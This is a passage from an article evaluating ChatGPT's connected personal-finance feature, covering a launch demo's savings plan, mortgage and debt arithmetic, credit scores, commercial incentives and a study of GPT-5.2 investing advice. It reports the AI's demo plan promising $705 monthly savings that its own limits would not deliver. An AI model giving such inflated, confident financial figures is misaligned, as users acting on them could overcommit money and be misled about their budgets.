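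The right correction depends on which accounts she has connected. If only the checking account were connected, the $1,000 payment would be ChatGPT's only evidence of what she bought with the card, and removing it would cut her apparent spending to $1,600, which is $1,000 too low. A saved correction can therefore become wrong later. If she tells ChatGPT never to count card payments and the card's connection then breaks, her new card purchases will be missing from the total and her spending will seem to fall. OpenAI says Finances may keep showing data from the last successful sync while a connection is down, so a sudden drop in spending is worth checking against the sync time.

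### Checking the launch post's savings plan

Setting a target is harder than totaling past spending because it requires predicting what will happen if the user changes something. The best-documented example is the savings plan OpenAI used in its launch post to demonstrate the connected feature.

The plan's spending limits would free far less than the promised $705 a month, as the earlier comparison with average spending showed. They would free roughly $240 to $345, counting the $30 a month for canceled subscriptions included in the plan's total. The table shows what would have to be true for the savings to reach $705. OpenAI did not make these calculations, which use the amounts in its example and treat 1 February to 9 May as 3.2 months.

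| Category | Average month | Plan's limit | Saving counted towards $705 | Monthly spending that saving assumes | Limit needed to save that much from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining and drinks | $503 | $450 | $200 | $650 | $303 |
| Shopping | $388 | $300 | $200 | $500 | $188 |
| Transportation | $450 | $400 | $150 | $550 | $300 |
| Groceries and household | $667 | $543–$652 | $125 | $668–$777 | $542 |

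The plan assumes that the user would otherwise spend $1,700 a month on dining, shopping and transportation combined, but the average was about $1,340. To save the promised amounts from that average, the user would have to limit dining to about $300 and shopping to about $190. These limits are much stricter than the ones in the plan, which ChatGPT describes as "realistic instead of restrictive".

Groceries come out best, because the lower weekly target of $125 would save almost exactly what the plan counts.

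ChatGPT says it relied mostly on February to April, and it may have measured the savings against an expensive month. The user could plausibly have spent $650 on dining in April, which would make the average for the rest of the period about $434 a month. They could also plausibly have spent $500 on shopping in April, which would make the average for the rest about $335.

But under that defense, the $705 is the saving compared with a summer in which every month is as expensive as April in all three categories. Someone who asks to "save a little bit more" would probably take it to mean $705 more than they usually save, and the reply includes nothing to correct that impression.

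A simpler possibility is that ChatGPT divided by the wrong number of months. Over 2.5 months, dining and shopping would average $648 and $500 a month, and keeping to the plan's limits would save $198 and $200, almost exactly the savings listed in the plan. The transportation and grocery figures don't fit this explanation nearly as well, so the match may be a coincidence. ChatGPT may also have picked round numbers that sounded reasonable.

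The $500 automatic transfer is the part most likely to cause trouble, because it would leave the user short by about $155 to $260 a month. From June to August, the shortfall would total $465 to $780, which would have to come out of the checking account or go onto a card. The transfer looks safe because even the low ends of the plan's savings ranges add up to $520, and ChatGPT treats the remaining $200 or so as a stretch goal.

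The example doesn't include enough information to tell whether the user could afford the transfer without the spending limits. A $110,000 salary is about $9,170 a month before tax, and the spending in the plan comes to only about $2,140, but the reply doesn't show take-home pay, rent or how much the user already saves. The user might already have $500 left over every month to cover the transfer, or rent and loan payments might take nearly everything else. An adviser would want to know this before suggesting an amount, and with connected accounts ChatGPT could probably have looked up most of it.

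The plan is only an illustration, and its general advice is sensible: saving automatically, focusing on the largest flexible categories and waiting a day before buying anything over $75. A user could follow all of it and be better off, as long as they didn't count on the $705.

TechRadar's reviewer saved $21.98 a month by canceling two subscriptions, which is within the launch plan's estimate of $20 to $50 for canceling one or two. He saved about $35 on food, much closer to the $53 that the dining limit would actually free up than to the plan's estimate of $200. This is one person's experience and only a rough guide, since he has different finances and wasn't following a plan with limits. Still, the subscription estimate, the smallest in the plan, looks the most realistic.

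### How much checking an answer needs

ChatGPT's answers about subscriptions are the safest to use because the user can check them almost immediately. If it lists a $9.99 music app, the user can recognize the charge or look it up, and after canceling can see whether the charges stop. Ruling out a false alarm takes a minute. If ChatGPT misses a subscription, the user keeps paying for it but is no worse off than before asking. Both the connected reviews and the Tom's Guide trial support this use, though they involved only two people in total.

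A spending total needs more care because a double-counted card bill isn't visible in it. The reviews show ChatGPT can produce a plausible breakdown from real accounts, but neither reviewer reports checking one against statements. It makes sense to check one full month when first connecting accounts, correct any errors, and check again after adding or losing an account. After that, looking over the largest transactions each month would catch most mistakes big enough to change a decision.

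Comparisons between months can be more reliable than the totals they're based on. If ChatGPT wrongly counts a $1,000 card payment as spending in both May and June, both totals are $1,000 too high, but the difference between them is right. If it makes the error only in June, spending can appear to jump when it didn't. It therefore makes sense to ask which transactions caused a large change, as TechRadar's reviewer did, before deciding to cut anything.

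Users should redo the arithmetic behind spending targets before setting up a transfer. For each category, they can subtract the proposed limit from average monthly spending, then add up the results. This takes a few minutes for the launch plan and would have revealed the problem. Asking ChatGPT to show the same subtraction may also work, since a reasoning model should do it correctly, but the user still needs to see the average it started from.

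Many people won't do any of this. NerdWallet, a personal finance website, found that 20% of Americans who had followed money advice from an AI chatbot acted on it right away, with no follow-up questions, further research or human input. That figure covers chatbots in general. Acting immediately is harmless when the advice is to cancel an unused music app, but it can do harm when the advice is to set up a $500 monthly transfer that the budget can't support, because the shortfall may not become obvious until the checking account runs low.

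## How good is the advice on buying a home, credit cards and debt?

There is very little direct evidence. OpenAI promotes Finances for planning major purchases and paying off debt, but no outside reviewer seems to have published a test of either use with real accounts connected. The detailed hands-on reviews cover only spending and subscriptions.

OpenAI offers one demonstration and one testimonial. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026) lists the demonstration's sample question, a request for a plan to buy a local house within five years. OpenAI's picture of the reply shows a plan that combines the user's finances with Chicago housing market data, but OpenAI reports no expert grade for it. The testimonial comes from Richard Sohn, the psychologist in the Pro test group, who says the feature gave him "a realistic monthly plan I could actually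 follow" for paying off his mortgage. The quotation doesn't include the size of the loan or its interest rate, so nobody else can judge whether the plan was good.

The remaining evidence comes from ChatGPT without account data and from the multiple-choice test, where GPT-5.4 did very well on buying versus renting and badly on debt. Because there are so few answers to grade, the most useful check is to work out what information a correct answer requires and whether ChatGPT is likely to have it.

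### What a home-buying plan needs

| Information | Do connected accounts supply it? |
|---|---|
| Income | Partly. Deposits show take-home pay, but lenders use pay before tax |
| Savings | Yes, for the accounts the user connects |
| Existing debts | Mostly. Some institutions leave out rates and due dates |
| Credit score | Partly. Experian supplies one, but a lender may use another |
| Price of the home | No |
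| Mortgage rate | No |
| Property tax and home insurance | No |
| How long the buyer will stay | No. The user has to say |

Account data describes the buyer but not the house, so ChatGPT has to get the rest of the information from the web, the user or another company's app. LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, has one such app. According to PYMNTS's *LendingTree Connects ChatGPT Conversations to Its Financial Services Marketplace* (2026), it lets people look up current mortgage and refinance rates in a conversation.

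An older test gives some idea of how ChatGPT handles the question without account data. GOBankingRates' *5 Simple Steps To Make a Budget With ChatGPT* describes how Fortune writer Ivana Pino asked for help budgeting for a $500,000 home and typed in her income, debts, regular expenses and savings. ChatGPT told her to pay off her credit cards, then her student loans, then build an emergency fund, reduce spending and save for a 20% down payment. It assumed she knew exactly how much she spent each month. Finances should fix that weakness if its spending totals are right.

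The order of the steps is more doubtful. Someone who pays off a large, low-interest student loan before building emergency savings could go years without any, and would have to put the next big car repair on a credit card.

ChatGPT has also given sensible advice about how much cash a buyer should keep. MoneyLion (2026), a company that sells financial products, reports that ChatGPT recommended holding $10,000 to $15,000 after closing, separate from everyday checking, and living with dated countertops for at least a year. Buyers can easily forget this reserve when they set a savings target. But the same sum doesn't suit everyone. It would last at least two and a half months for a household that spends $4,000 a month, but less than two months for one that spends $8,000. If users connected their financial accounts, ChatGPT could adjust the reserve to their household.

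### Working out the payment

The monthly payment on a fixed-rate mortgage is:

*M = P × r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)*

Here *P* is the amount borrowed, *r* is the annual interest rate divided by 12, and *n* is the number of monthly payments. Lenders then look at the debt-to-income ratio:

*debt-to-income ratio = monthly debt payments ÷ monthly income before tax*

For a mortgage application, the debt payments include the new mortgage, property tax and home insurance. A traditional guideline is to keep the debt-to-income ratio at or below 36%, although many lenders accept more.

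A hypothetical buyer earns $110,000 a year, the same salary as in OpenAI's savings example, or $9,167 a month before tax. The buyer wants a $400,000 home and has $80,000 for a 20% down payment, leaving $320,000 to borrow over 30 years. The 6.5% interest rate is an assumption, as are the tax, insurance and loan payments. A real buyer would need a current rate, such as the national average that the mortgage company Freddie Mac publishes weekly.

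| Monthly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Mortgage payment | $2,023 |
| Property tax | $650 |
| Home insurance | $150 |
| Car and student loans | $500 |
| Total | $3,323 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 36% |

A reasoning model should have no trouble with this formula. The inputs are where an answer is more likely to go wrong:

- **Missing costs.** Without property tax and insurance, the ratio drops to 28% and the home looks comfortably affordable.
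- **The wrong income.** If ChatGPT divides by take-home pay of, say, $6,900, because that is what reaches the checking account, the ratio jumps to 48%. The buyer might give up on a home that a lender would approve.
- **An old rate.** Half a percentage point changes the payment by about $105 a month. A model that relied on a rate of 3%, typical of 2021, would put the payment at $1,349, which is $674 too low.

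Account data could be valuable after this calculation. Lenders' ratios leave out most living costs, so a couple paying $1,800 a month for childcare can have the same ratio as a couple with no children. The buyer in this example has $3,577 of take-home pay left each month after housing and debts. Finances could compare that with the buyer's usual spending on everything else, which a standard mortgage calculator can't do.

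How long the buyer stays can change whether buying or renting is cheaper. Suppose buying the home and later selling it cost $32,000 in fees, or 8% of the price. Spread over 10 years, that is $267 a month. Over two years, it is $1,333 a month, which could easily make renting cheaper. Bank records don't show whether the buyer expects to change jobs in two years, so ChatGPT has to ask in order to give a good answer.

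The same figures show why Sohn's testimonial is hard to interpret. Paying an extra $200 a month on this mortgage would clear it in a little over 23 years instead of 30 and save about $105,000 in interest. That may be an excellent plan at 6.5%, but a homeowner with a 3% mortgage and a savings account paying 4% after tax would do better to put the $200 in savings. Anyone carrying a balance on a high-interest card should almost certainly pay that off first.

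### Five years of a small error

A five-year plan depends heavily on how much the buyer can save each month. OpenAI's demonstration plan, which promised $705 a month but would free only about $240 to $345, covered just three months. Over five years, the same error would look like this, ignoring interest:

| | Monthly saving | Saved after five years |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's estimate | $705 | $42,300 |
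| High end of the recalculation | $345 | $20,700 |
| Low end of the recalculation | $240 | $14,400 |

Suppose the buyer of the $400,000 home already has $40,000 and needs another $40,000 for the down payment. Saving that much would take just under five years at $705 a month, almost 10 years at $345, and almost 14 years at $240.

If the buyer went ahead after five years anyway and set nothing aside for closing costs or emergencies, the down payment would be between $54,400 and $60,700. At the low end, the larger loan would add about $160 to the monthly payment. Lenders also usually charge for mortgage insurance when the down payment is under 20%.

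Keeping accounts connected could help here, because ChatGPT can compare the plan with actual savings. After six months, the savings account should have grown by $4,230. If it has grown by only $1,440 to $2,070, the buyer can revise the target with four and a half years left. The comparison won't happen by itself, so it's worth asking ChatGPT for one every few months.

### Paying off cards without the interest rates

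The closest thing to a test of ChatGPT's debt advice used no account data. Kiplinger gave an unspecified version of ChatGPT the finances of an invented 35-year-old who earned $65,000, owed $1,200 on a credit card and had five years left on a student loan with payments of $300 a month. ChatGPT recommended paying off the card quickly, keeping the student loan on schedule and raising retirement contributions from 4% of salary to at least 8%.

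Paying off the credit card first was a safe choice even though the scenario included no interest rates, because cards usually charge much higher interest than student loans. The retirement advice is harder to combine with this, since the extra 4% comes to about $217 a month before tax, which could clear the card in roughly six months. An employer's matching contribution might justify doing both, but otherwise ChatGPT should have put the steps in order. Kiplinger made a similar criticism, that someone on a limited budget can't do everything at once.

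The usual way to minimize interest is to make the minimum payment on every debt and put any spare money towards the one with the highest rate. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can have the balances on a user's cards but not the interest rates, which makes it harder to tell which of two cards to pay down first.

Suppose a user owes $6,000 on Card A at 28% interest and $3,000 on Card B at 12%. She can pay $500 a month, including fixed minimums of $200 on Card A and $100 on Card B. The remaining $200 goes to whichever card she is trying to clear first. Once that card is paid off, the full $500 goes to the other. She makes no new purchases.

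| | Card A first | Card B first |
|---|---|---|
| Time to clear both | 22 months | 23 months |
| Total interest | $1,943 | $2,438 |

Without the interest rates, ChatGPT might well suggest starting with Card B because it has the smaller balance. Some people prefer that method because clearing one card early keeps them motivated. Here it costs $495 extra, and she needs to know that to decide whether the motivation is worth it.

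The user can find both rates on her card statements and save them as financial memories. ChatGPT might also be able to estimate them from the transactions. If Card A charged $140 in interest last month on a balance of $6,000, the annual rate is about $140 ÷ $6,000 × 12, or 28%. This doesn't work for a card with a temporary 0% offer, where the important fact is the date the offer ends.

Getting the monthly budget wrong would be worse than getting the order of repayment wrong. If the planned spending cuts never happened and she had only the $300 for the minimums, the debts would take 47 months to clear and cost about $4,810 in interest. ChatGPT could rank the cards correctly and still give her a payoff date two years too early.

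### Credit reports, and a score the lender may not use

Credit utilization is a person's total card balances divided by their total card limits, and a high figure tends to lower a credit score. The user above owes $9,000. If Card A has a limit of $8,000 and Card B has a limit of $12,000, her limits total $20,000 and her utilization is 45%. Paying off Card B would lower it to 30%.

ChatGPT might not show the improvement right away. OpenAI says the Experian report updates monthly and contains the balance each lender last reported, while the linked bank data can be much newer. Lenders also typically report once a month. If she paid off the card just after the lender reported, and the lender's next report reached Experian just after ChatGPT's monthly update, ChatGPT could keep showing the old balance from Experian for nearly two months.

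During that time, ChatGPT has two different balances for the same card. If it relies on the report, ChatGPT could advise her to pay down a card she has already cleared, or to put off a mortgage application for no reason. She can avoid this by asking for the date of each balance. The reported balance still matters for a mortgage application, because the lender will look at a credit report, not her bank's app.

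The score itself is a bigger problem for home buyers. Finances shows VantageScore 3.0, one of several formulas for turning a credit report into a number between 300 and 850. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that only some lenders use it, that other versions of VantageScore can give different results, and that a lower score from a lender can mean a higher interest rate or a refusal.

Mortgage lenders use a different score from VantageScore 3.0, according to Ali Ault, who has arranged home loans for 23 years. In *'ChatGPT is wrong about credit all the time,' industry veteran says* (Sexton, 2026), Ault gives the example of a borrower who sees a score of 700 in an app and then learns that the lender has 640. If the lower score raised the rate on the $320,000 mortgage by half a percentage point, the borrower would pay about $106 more a month.

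Ault also makes the much broader claim in the headline, arguing that chatbots absorb bad credit advice from social media and that people who don't know the right answer can't spot a wrong one. This is expert opinion, and she sells her own credit software. She doesn't list any questions, give an error rate or name a model, so her claim is no evidence of whether GPT-5.5 or its successors improved on earlier versions. She does say that two credit tools made for loan officers have also been wrong, which suggests that the subject is difficult for software in general.

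OpenAI's help page suggests asking, "What should I understand about my credit before applying for a mortgage?" This question is a good test of the feature. A sound reply would explain early on that the lender may not use the score shown in the dashboard, and would tell the user to ask which score it does use. If ChatGPT presents a VantageScore of 700 as the number that will set the mortgage rate, a buyer could misjudge their borrowing costs by hundreds of dollars a month, or misjudge the price they can afford.

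### Choosing a card from a user's spending

Finances ought to be well suited to recommending credit cards, because the best rewards card depends on what a person buys. OpenAI's demonstration user spends about $670 a month on groceries and household goods and $500 on dining. On that spending, a card that costs $95 a year and pays 3% on groceries and dining but 1% elsewhere would earn about $45 a year more, after the fee, than a free card that pays 2% on everything.

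The advantage disappears if ChatGPT's categories don't match the card company's. Suppose a third of the "groceries and household" spending is at large general stores, which many card companies don't count as grocery stores. Those purchases earn 1% instead of 3%, and the card with the fee ends up about $8 worse than the one without. To catch this, ChatGPT would need each card's current terms, which bank data doesn't contain.

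Rewards hardly matter for someone who carries a balance. The $6,000 on Card A costs about $1,680 in interest over a year if the balance doesn't fall, far more than either card pays in rewards. A good adviser would ask about the debt before discussing rewards. ChatGPT often has access to this information when the user has connected their accounts, but no published test shows how reliably it factors the debt into its advice.

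### Has the Intuit plan launched?

In May, OpenAI planned to offer card recommendations, approval odds and applications inside ChatGPT. Part of that plan is now available through Intuit's ChatGPT app for Credit Karma, its credit-score and loan-shopping service. Logged-in users in the United States on the Free, Plus and Pro plans can use the app to look for cards and loans that fit their finances and that they are more likely to get.

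The app falls short of the full plan in two ways. First, ChatGPT still cannot open accounts, and Intuit says that users act on its credit coaching within Credit Karma. Second, the app is separate from the bank connections in Finances, and neither company says that it uses the transactions synced through Plaid. National Mortgage News' *OpenAI–Intuit deal brings financial actions to ChatGPT* reports that the partnership aimed to match people with cards and mortgages using both their spending patterns and approval odds. Users can get both kinds of information in ChatGPT today, but may have to combine them themselves.

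Approval odds are useful because applying for a card can temporarily lower a credit score even if the lender refuses the application. But they don't measure whether the card is a good deal. For example, a person with damaged credit may be very likely to be approved for a card with a 30% interest rate.

### Who gets paid when a user takes the card?

Credit Plainly's *Is Credit Karma Free?* explains that Credit Karma makes part of its money when members get approved for products it recommends. This gives it a reason to show people cards they can get, which helps them avoid refusals, but it could also lead it to favor cards that pay larger commissions. Users could easily miss this because the differences between cards are often small. If the $95 card paid $150 more in commission than the free one, few users would notice that choosing it left them $8 a year worse off.

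Other companies with products to sell are moving into ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card* (2026) reports that Experian, which already supplies the credit reports in Finances, is building a marketplace for financial products in ChatGPT. Synchrony, which issues store cards for Amazon, Walmart and Lowe's, has an app for finding the company's savings and offers, according to PYMNTS's *Synchrony Debuts ChatGPT Plugin to Promote Offers* (2026). A card issuer's app is unlikely to give users a neutral comparison of the market when they ask for a recommendation.

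OpenAI also has a commercial relationship with Intuit. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit to Spend Over $100 Million on OpenAI Models in New Deal* (2025) reports that Intuit agreed to spend that amount over several years when it promised to bring its apps to ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore earns money from a company whose products its users may ask about, but there is no evidence that this affects which cards ChatGPT recommends.

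OpenAI's launch announcement calls Intuit a trusted partner. Neither the announcement nor the help page for Finances explains whether OpenAI receives anything when a user applies for a card, or whether payments can influence a recommendation. ChatGPT also isn't a fiduciary, so OpenAI isn't promising to put the user's interests first.

Some competitors are more specific about commercial influence. In a disclosure printed with Palmer's *I Put a Chatbot’s Financial Advice to the Test*, NerdWallet says that payments from partners may affect which products it highlights and where they appear, except for mortgages and other home loans. It says these payments don't affect its editors' ratings. Anthropic promoted its own personal finance tools partly by promising no ads, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026), although a product without ads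 could still earn commissions.

Until OpenAI publishes a rule of this kind for Finances, users can protect themselves by asking where a recommendation came from. The same conversation may include cards ChatGPT found on the web and cards offered by Credit Karma, but only the Credit Karma cards come from a company that may be paid when a user is approved. Users can also ask ChatGPT to compare the offer with two cards from outside the app, in dollars per year based on their own spending, which should expose most bad deals.

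## How good is the advice on investing and retirement?

Finances has two panels for people who connect investment accounts. One shows how a portfolio divides among stocks, bonds, exchange-traded funds (ETFs, which trade like a single stock), cash and crypto. The other lists each stock holding with its current value, its size and how much it moved that day. OpenAI suggests asking, "How is my portfolio allocated?" According to Whatschat, OpenAI's sample questions at launch included a harder one, "What's the biggest risk in my portfolio?"

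The categories in the first panel overlap, because an ETF can hold stocks, bonds or gold. OpenAI doesn't explain how the panel handles this. If it sorts by type of product, someone with $60,000 in a stock ETF and $40,000 in a bond ETF would appear to hold 100% ETFs, which wouldn't show how risky the portfolio is. Asking ChatGPT for the equity share, the percentage of the portfolio held in stocks either directly or through funds, is more useful.

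Whether a portfolio is too risky can depend on facts that aren't in it. An engineer who keeps a third of her savings in her employer's stock could lose her job and much of her savings in the same month. ChatGPT can see the stock and might recognize the employer from her pay deposits, but some institutions share an account's balance without its holdings, and then it could miss the stock. The account data also doesn't show when she will need the money. A portfolio that is 90% stocks may suit someone who will retire in 30 years, but not someone who needs a down payment next spring.

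### Two portfolio reviews without connected accounts

No reviewer seems to have published a test of investing or retirement questions in Finances itself. TechRadar's reviewer asked about spending, and Kiplinger's investment and retirement scenarios used invented people.

*ChatGPT's Portfolio Advice*, a June 2026 post on the personal finance forum HumbleDollar, describes a test of ChatGPT without linked account data. The writer, who has a certified financial planner and more than 40 years' experience of investing without one, typed in the details of the household's retirement accounts, taxable accounts and a real estate investment. The writer doesn't name the model. ChatGPT graded the portfolio "A- to an A" and gave advice "very similar" to the planner's and to what the writer already intended to do.

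ChatGPT's agreement with a planner who knows the client is encouraging, but this was an easy test. The portfolio was already in good shape, so a chatbot that praised every portfolio would have passed. The writer also knew to tell ChatGPT that the taxable investments had risen a lot since their purchase, which changed its analysis. A less experienced investor might have left that out and followed advice to sell. Selling $50,000 of a fund bought for $20,000 would mean $4,500 in tax at a 15% rate. The post doesn't list the recommendations, so nobody else can check them.

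The other review tested a different company's model, Anthropic's Claude. In Advisor Perspectives' *How AI Portfolio Recommendations Hold Up* (2026), financial adviser Allan Roth gave Claude four account statements, about 20 pages in all, and asked for a summary and advice on investing $80,000 of new cash. He set a target of 68% in stocks, with two-thirds of that in American stocks. Roth had helped design the portfolio, so he knew what a good answer would look like.

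He thought the summary was beautiful. Claude correctly identified that the cash was new, that the funds were cheap and well diversified, and that the equity share was below the target. But it left more than $200,000 of taxable investments out of some tables, and its totals kept changing. It also recommended selling a US government bond because it mistook the bond's 0.125% interest rate for its yield. The owner had bought the bond at a discount, which made the yield higher. For example, a bond that pays 0.125% a year and returns $1,000 in two years yields about 3.8% a year to someone who buys it for $930.

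When Roth asked Claude to check its arithmetic, Claude ran code and fixed many of the errors, though he still thought a person needed to correct the recommendations. He would have given the work a passing grade in an introductory investments class. His result can't be applied to GPT-5.5, but it shows why the HumbleDollar writer's satisfaction is weak evidence. Claude's report was also clear and mostly sensible, and only someone who added up the accounts would have found the missing $200,000.

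### A study of 1,000 people's questions

The most thorough evidence on investing comes from *AI Financial Advice*, a paper by Taha Choukhmane, Tim de Silva, Weidong Lin and Matthew Akuzawa, researchers at MIT and Stanford. The paper did not test GPT-5.5 or use connected accounts. Its main model was GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

GPT-5.5 would probably have given similar advice, since OpenAI released it between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. This is less certain for GPT-5.5 Thinking, because GPT-5.2 ran at a low reasoning setting.

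Choukhmane and his colleagues recruited 1,000 American adults online to write their own prompts, whereas many chatbot studies use questions written by researchers. Each person wrote three prompts for an AI tool: a description of their finances, a question about how much to spend over the coming year, and a question about how to divide savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers kept 952 sets after removing 33 that failed a check for AI-written responses and 15 that were too vague. The three prompts together averaged 97 words, and fewer than half of the sets mentioned a dollar amount. One person asked where to invest "starting with $50 & consistently adding $25 a month after".

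To see where the advice would lead over decades, the researchers used a life cycle model, which simulates how a person earns, saves, invests and spends from early adulthood to death. They simulated 1,000 people who start at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. These people get raises, change jobs, lose jobs and pay taxes. They can put their savings into cash and bonds, diversified stock funds, individual stocks, or other risky assets such as crypto and gold. Cash and bonds earn 2% a year after inflation. Stock funds earn 6.4 percentage points more on average, but their returns vary widely from year to year.

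Each simulated year has five steps:

1. The simulation records the person's age, job status, income and savings.
2. It picks requests written by a real respondent of similar age, income and job status, and replaces the respondent's numbers with the simulated person's.
3. GPT-5.2 replies in 200 words or fewer, with no memory of earlier years.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into dollar amounts for spending and for each type of investment.
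5. The simulation draws that year's investment returns and any change in job or pay, which determine where the person starts the next year.

In the researchers' example, a 26-year-old respondent who takes home $62,223 and has $24,380 saved asks how to enjoy life more without giving up savings. GPT-5.2 suggests keeping three to six months of expenses in cash, investing 15% to 25% of gross pay, and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converts this advice into $44,378 of spending, $12,445 for stock funds and $5,400 for cash and bonds.

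The conversion is debatable. The $12,445 is 20% of take-home pay, but the advice referred to gross pay. The $5,400 is 12 months of the fun money at $450 a month, so GPT-5 Mini may have counted as savings what GPT-5.2 meant the person to spend. It's hard to be sure, because topping up the emergency fund would have taken almost the same amount. Such slips probably don't explain the main findings, because most of the patterns barely changed when the researchers had GPT-5.2 return the numbers itself.

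The researchers compared the results with three benchmarks. The first was what the respondents said they did with their own money. The second was the best plan for each simulated person according to the life cycle model. The third was the advice GPT-5.2 gave when the researchers replaced the respondents' requests with their own detailed "academic" prompt.

### What the advice got right

Following the advice would leave most people better prepared than they are now. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, but in the simulation almost everyone had more than that by age 30. Cash reserves came up in 84% of GPT-5.2's replies, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned them.

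Respondents' average equity share was about 30%, and a third owned no stocks. Almost all the simulated people owned stocks, and their average equity share was about 65%, falling after age 45. Nearly all their stock holdings were in diversified funds. By retirement, about half held assets like crypto or gold, but those who did kept only 2% to 3% of their wealth in them.

These large improvements take years of following the advice. When the researchers applied one reply to each respondent's actual finances, stock ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points and the average equity share by about 5.

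GPT-5.2 also adjusted its advice sensibly to what people wrote, which a rigid rule such as "save 20%" would not do. When people mentioned inflation or a possible recession, it recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of their income and holding slightly less in stocks. When they mentioned financial hardship, it recommended saving about 10 points less.

Some replies also named specific products. Vanguard's appeared in 7% of replies and iShares funds in 3.4%, usually without the user having asked. De Silva considers such funds reasonable choices, but he points out in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) that AI companies may have an incentive to steer people towards certain products. The study found no evidence of steering, but it didn't look for payments.

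De Silva also told Blumberg that ChatGPT's advice is better than what many people rely on, which is friends and family or a simple internet search. That may well be true, but the study didn't test those sources. It compared ChatGPT's advice with people's actual finances, which may not reflect the advice they got, because people often don't follow good advice.

### Too much saving in middle age

The advice looks less impressive next to the life cycle model's own plan. The table gives averages for simulated people with jobs:

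| Age | Yearly spending, GPT-5.2's advice | Yearly spending, life cycle model | Equity share, GPT-5.2's advice | Equity share, life cycle model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | $34,600 | $25,500 | 45% | 86% |
| 30–39 | $47,800 | $43,500 | 69% | 97% |
| 40–49 | $53,900 | $64,900 | 73% | 82% |
| 50–59 | $54,900 | $85,800 | 66% | 67% |
| 60–64 | $53,400 | $99,200 | 59% | 57% |

From age 50, GPT-5.2 and the life cycle model recommend almost the same share in stocks. They differ most for people in their twenties, for whom the life cycle model recommends nearly twice as much. In that model, a young worker's future pay is fairly steady and acts like a large bond, so their savings can take more risk. I am wary of treating this gap as a failure by GPT-5.2.

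A 25-year-old with $10,000 who followed the life cycle model would have only $1,400 outside the stock market, which might not cover one car repair.

The advice on spending is harder to defend. People who followed GPT-5.2's advice spent more than the life cycle model recommends in their twenties and thirties, and much less from their forties on. In their early sixties, those still working had an average of $2.1 million, compared with $1.3 million under the life cycle model.

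The researchers summarized this with a discount factor, β, which measures patience. In the life cycle model, a person tries to maximize:

*u(c₁) + β × u(c₂) + β² × u(c₃) + …*

Here *c₁* is spending in the first year, *c₂* is spending in the second, and *u* is the satisfaction from spending. Most people care somewhat more about the present, so β is normally a little below 1. The value that best fits GPT-5.2's advice is 1.034, which would mean caring almost four times as much about spending at 65 as about the same spending at 25. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the best-fitting value is 1.032.

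GPT-5.2 may set high targets because people tend to miss them. If people told to save 20% usually manage 12%, they might end up saving about the right amount. But someone who follows the advice exactly would spend too little for decades and end up with more money than they need.

### Job loss and retirement

When a simulated worker lost a job, income fell by about half, and the spending GPT-5.2 recommended fell by a similar proportion. Under the life cycle model, spending barely fell because people used the savings they had built up for this purpose.

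The advice was severe. Unemployed people in their thirties had, on average, about $164,000 in savings and $22,000 a year in benefits after tax. Following the advice, they spent $19,300 a year, so they were still adding to their savings while unemployed. Workers of the same age spent $47,800. Matching that for a full year would have used about $25,800, or 16%, of the unemployed group's savings.

Some caution makes sense because nobody knows how long a job search will last. But a household can't halve its rent right away, and someone with more than three years' spending in reserve doesn't need to.

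Retirees got similarly cautious advice. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings a year, which many human advisers also use as a rule of thumb. In the life cycle model, almost nobody withdrew so little.

Suppose a 65-year-old has $1 million, earns a safe 2% after inflation and withdraws $40,000 at the end of each year. At 90, about $359,000 is left. Withdrawing $51,200 a year would use up the money at 90, so a retiree who follows the rule spends $11,200 less each year.

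Whether that is a mistake depends on the retiree. The life cycle model assumes that nobody lives past 90 or wants to leave an inheritance, and it doesn't include large bills for medical or nursing care. A retiree with any of these concerns has good reason to hold money back. But GPT-5.2 recommended much the same rate to nearly everyone.

GPT-5.2 also relied on round numbers elsewhere. In the simulation, 31% of saving rates were multiples of 10%, and 34% of the amounts saved were multiples of $5,000. Round numbers are easy to remember and do little harm by themselves, but these figures suggest that GPT-5.2 often used a familiar rule instead of working out an answer for the person asking.

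### A 60/40 portfolio that drifts

GPT-5.2 rarely told people to rebalance, which means buying and selling to return a portfolio to its intended mix. Suppose an investor wants 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, and starts with $100,000. Stocks then rise 30% while bonds stay flat:

| | Stocks | Bonds | Total | Equity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | 60% |
| After stocks rise 30% | $78,000 | $40,000 | $118,000 | 66% |
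| After rebalancing | $70,800 | $47,200 | $118,000 | 60% |

Rebalancing means moving $7,200 from stocks to bonds. If stocks then fall 30%, the rebalanced portfolio loses $21,240 and the unrebalanced one loses $23,400. If stocks rise another 30% instead, the investor who didn't rebalance ends up $2,160 ahead. Rebalancing therefore keeps risk at the level the investor chose, but doesn't reliably make more money. One year's drift is minor, but after three such years without rebalancing, stocks would make up 77% of the portfolio.

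In the study, people's equity shares moved almost one-for-one with the market, as if nobody had adjusted their portfolios. Earlier research found about half as much inertia among real households. GPT-5.2 tended to suggest where to put new savings and recommend leaving existing investments alone.

That wouldn't do much for the investor above. If she adds $10,000 and splits it 60/40, her equity share falls only from 66.1% to 65.6%. Putting the whole $10,000 into bonds would bring it down to 60.9%, without selling anything or owing tax on gains. She probably has to tell ChatGPT her target and ask how to get back to it to get this advice, because Finances can show her current mix, but the account data doesn't show that she wanted 60/40.

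### What a better prompt fixed

The academic prompt listed the person's age, job, income and holdings, and the expected investment returns. It also specified that the person didn't want to leave an inheritance and that GPT-5.2 should act as a professional adviser in the client's best interest.

Several problems were smaller with GPT-5.2, which used fewer round numbers and recommended spending more in retirement. Its recommended spending also fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner. The estimated β, a measure of patience, dropped from 1.034 to 0.99, which is a much more ordinary value.

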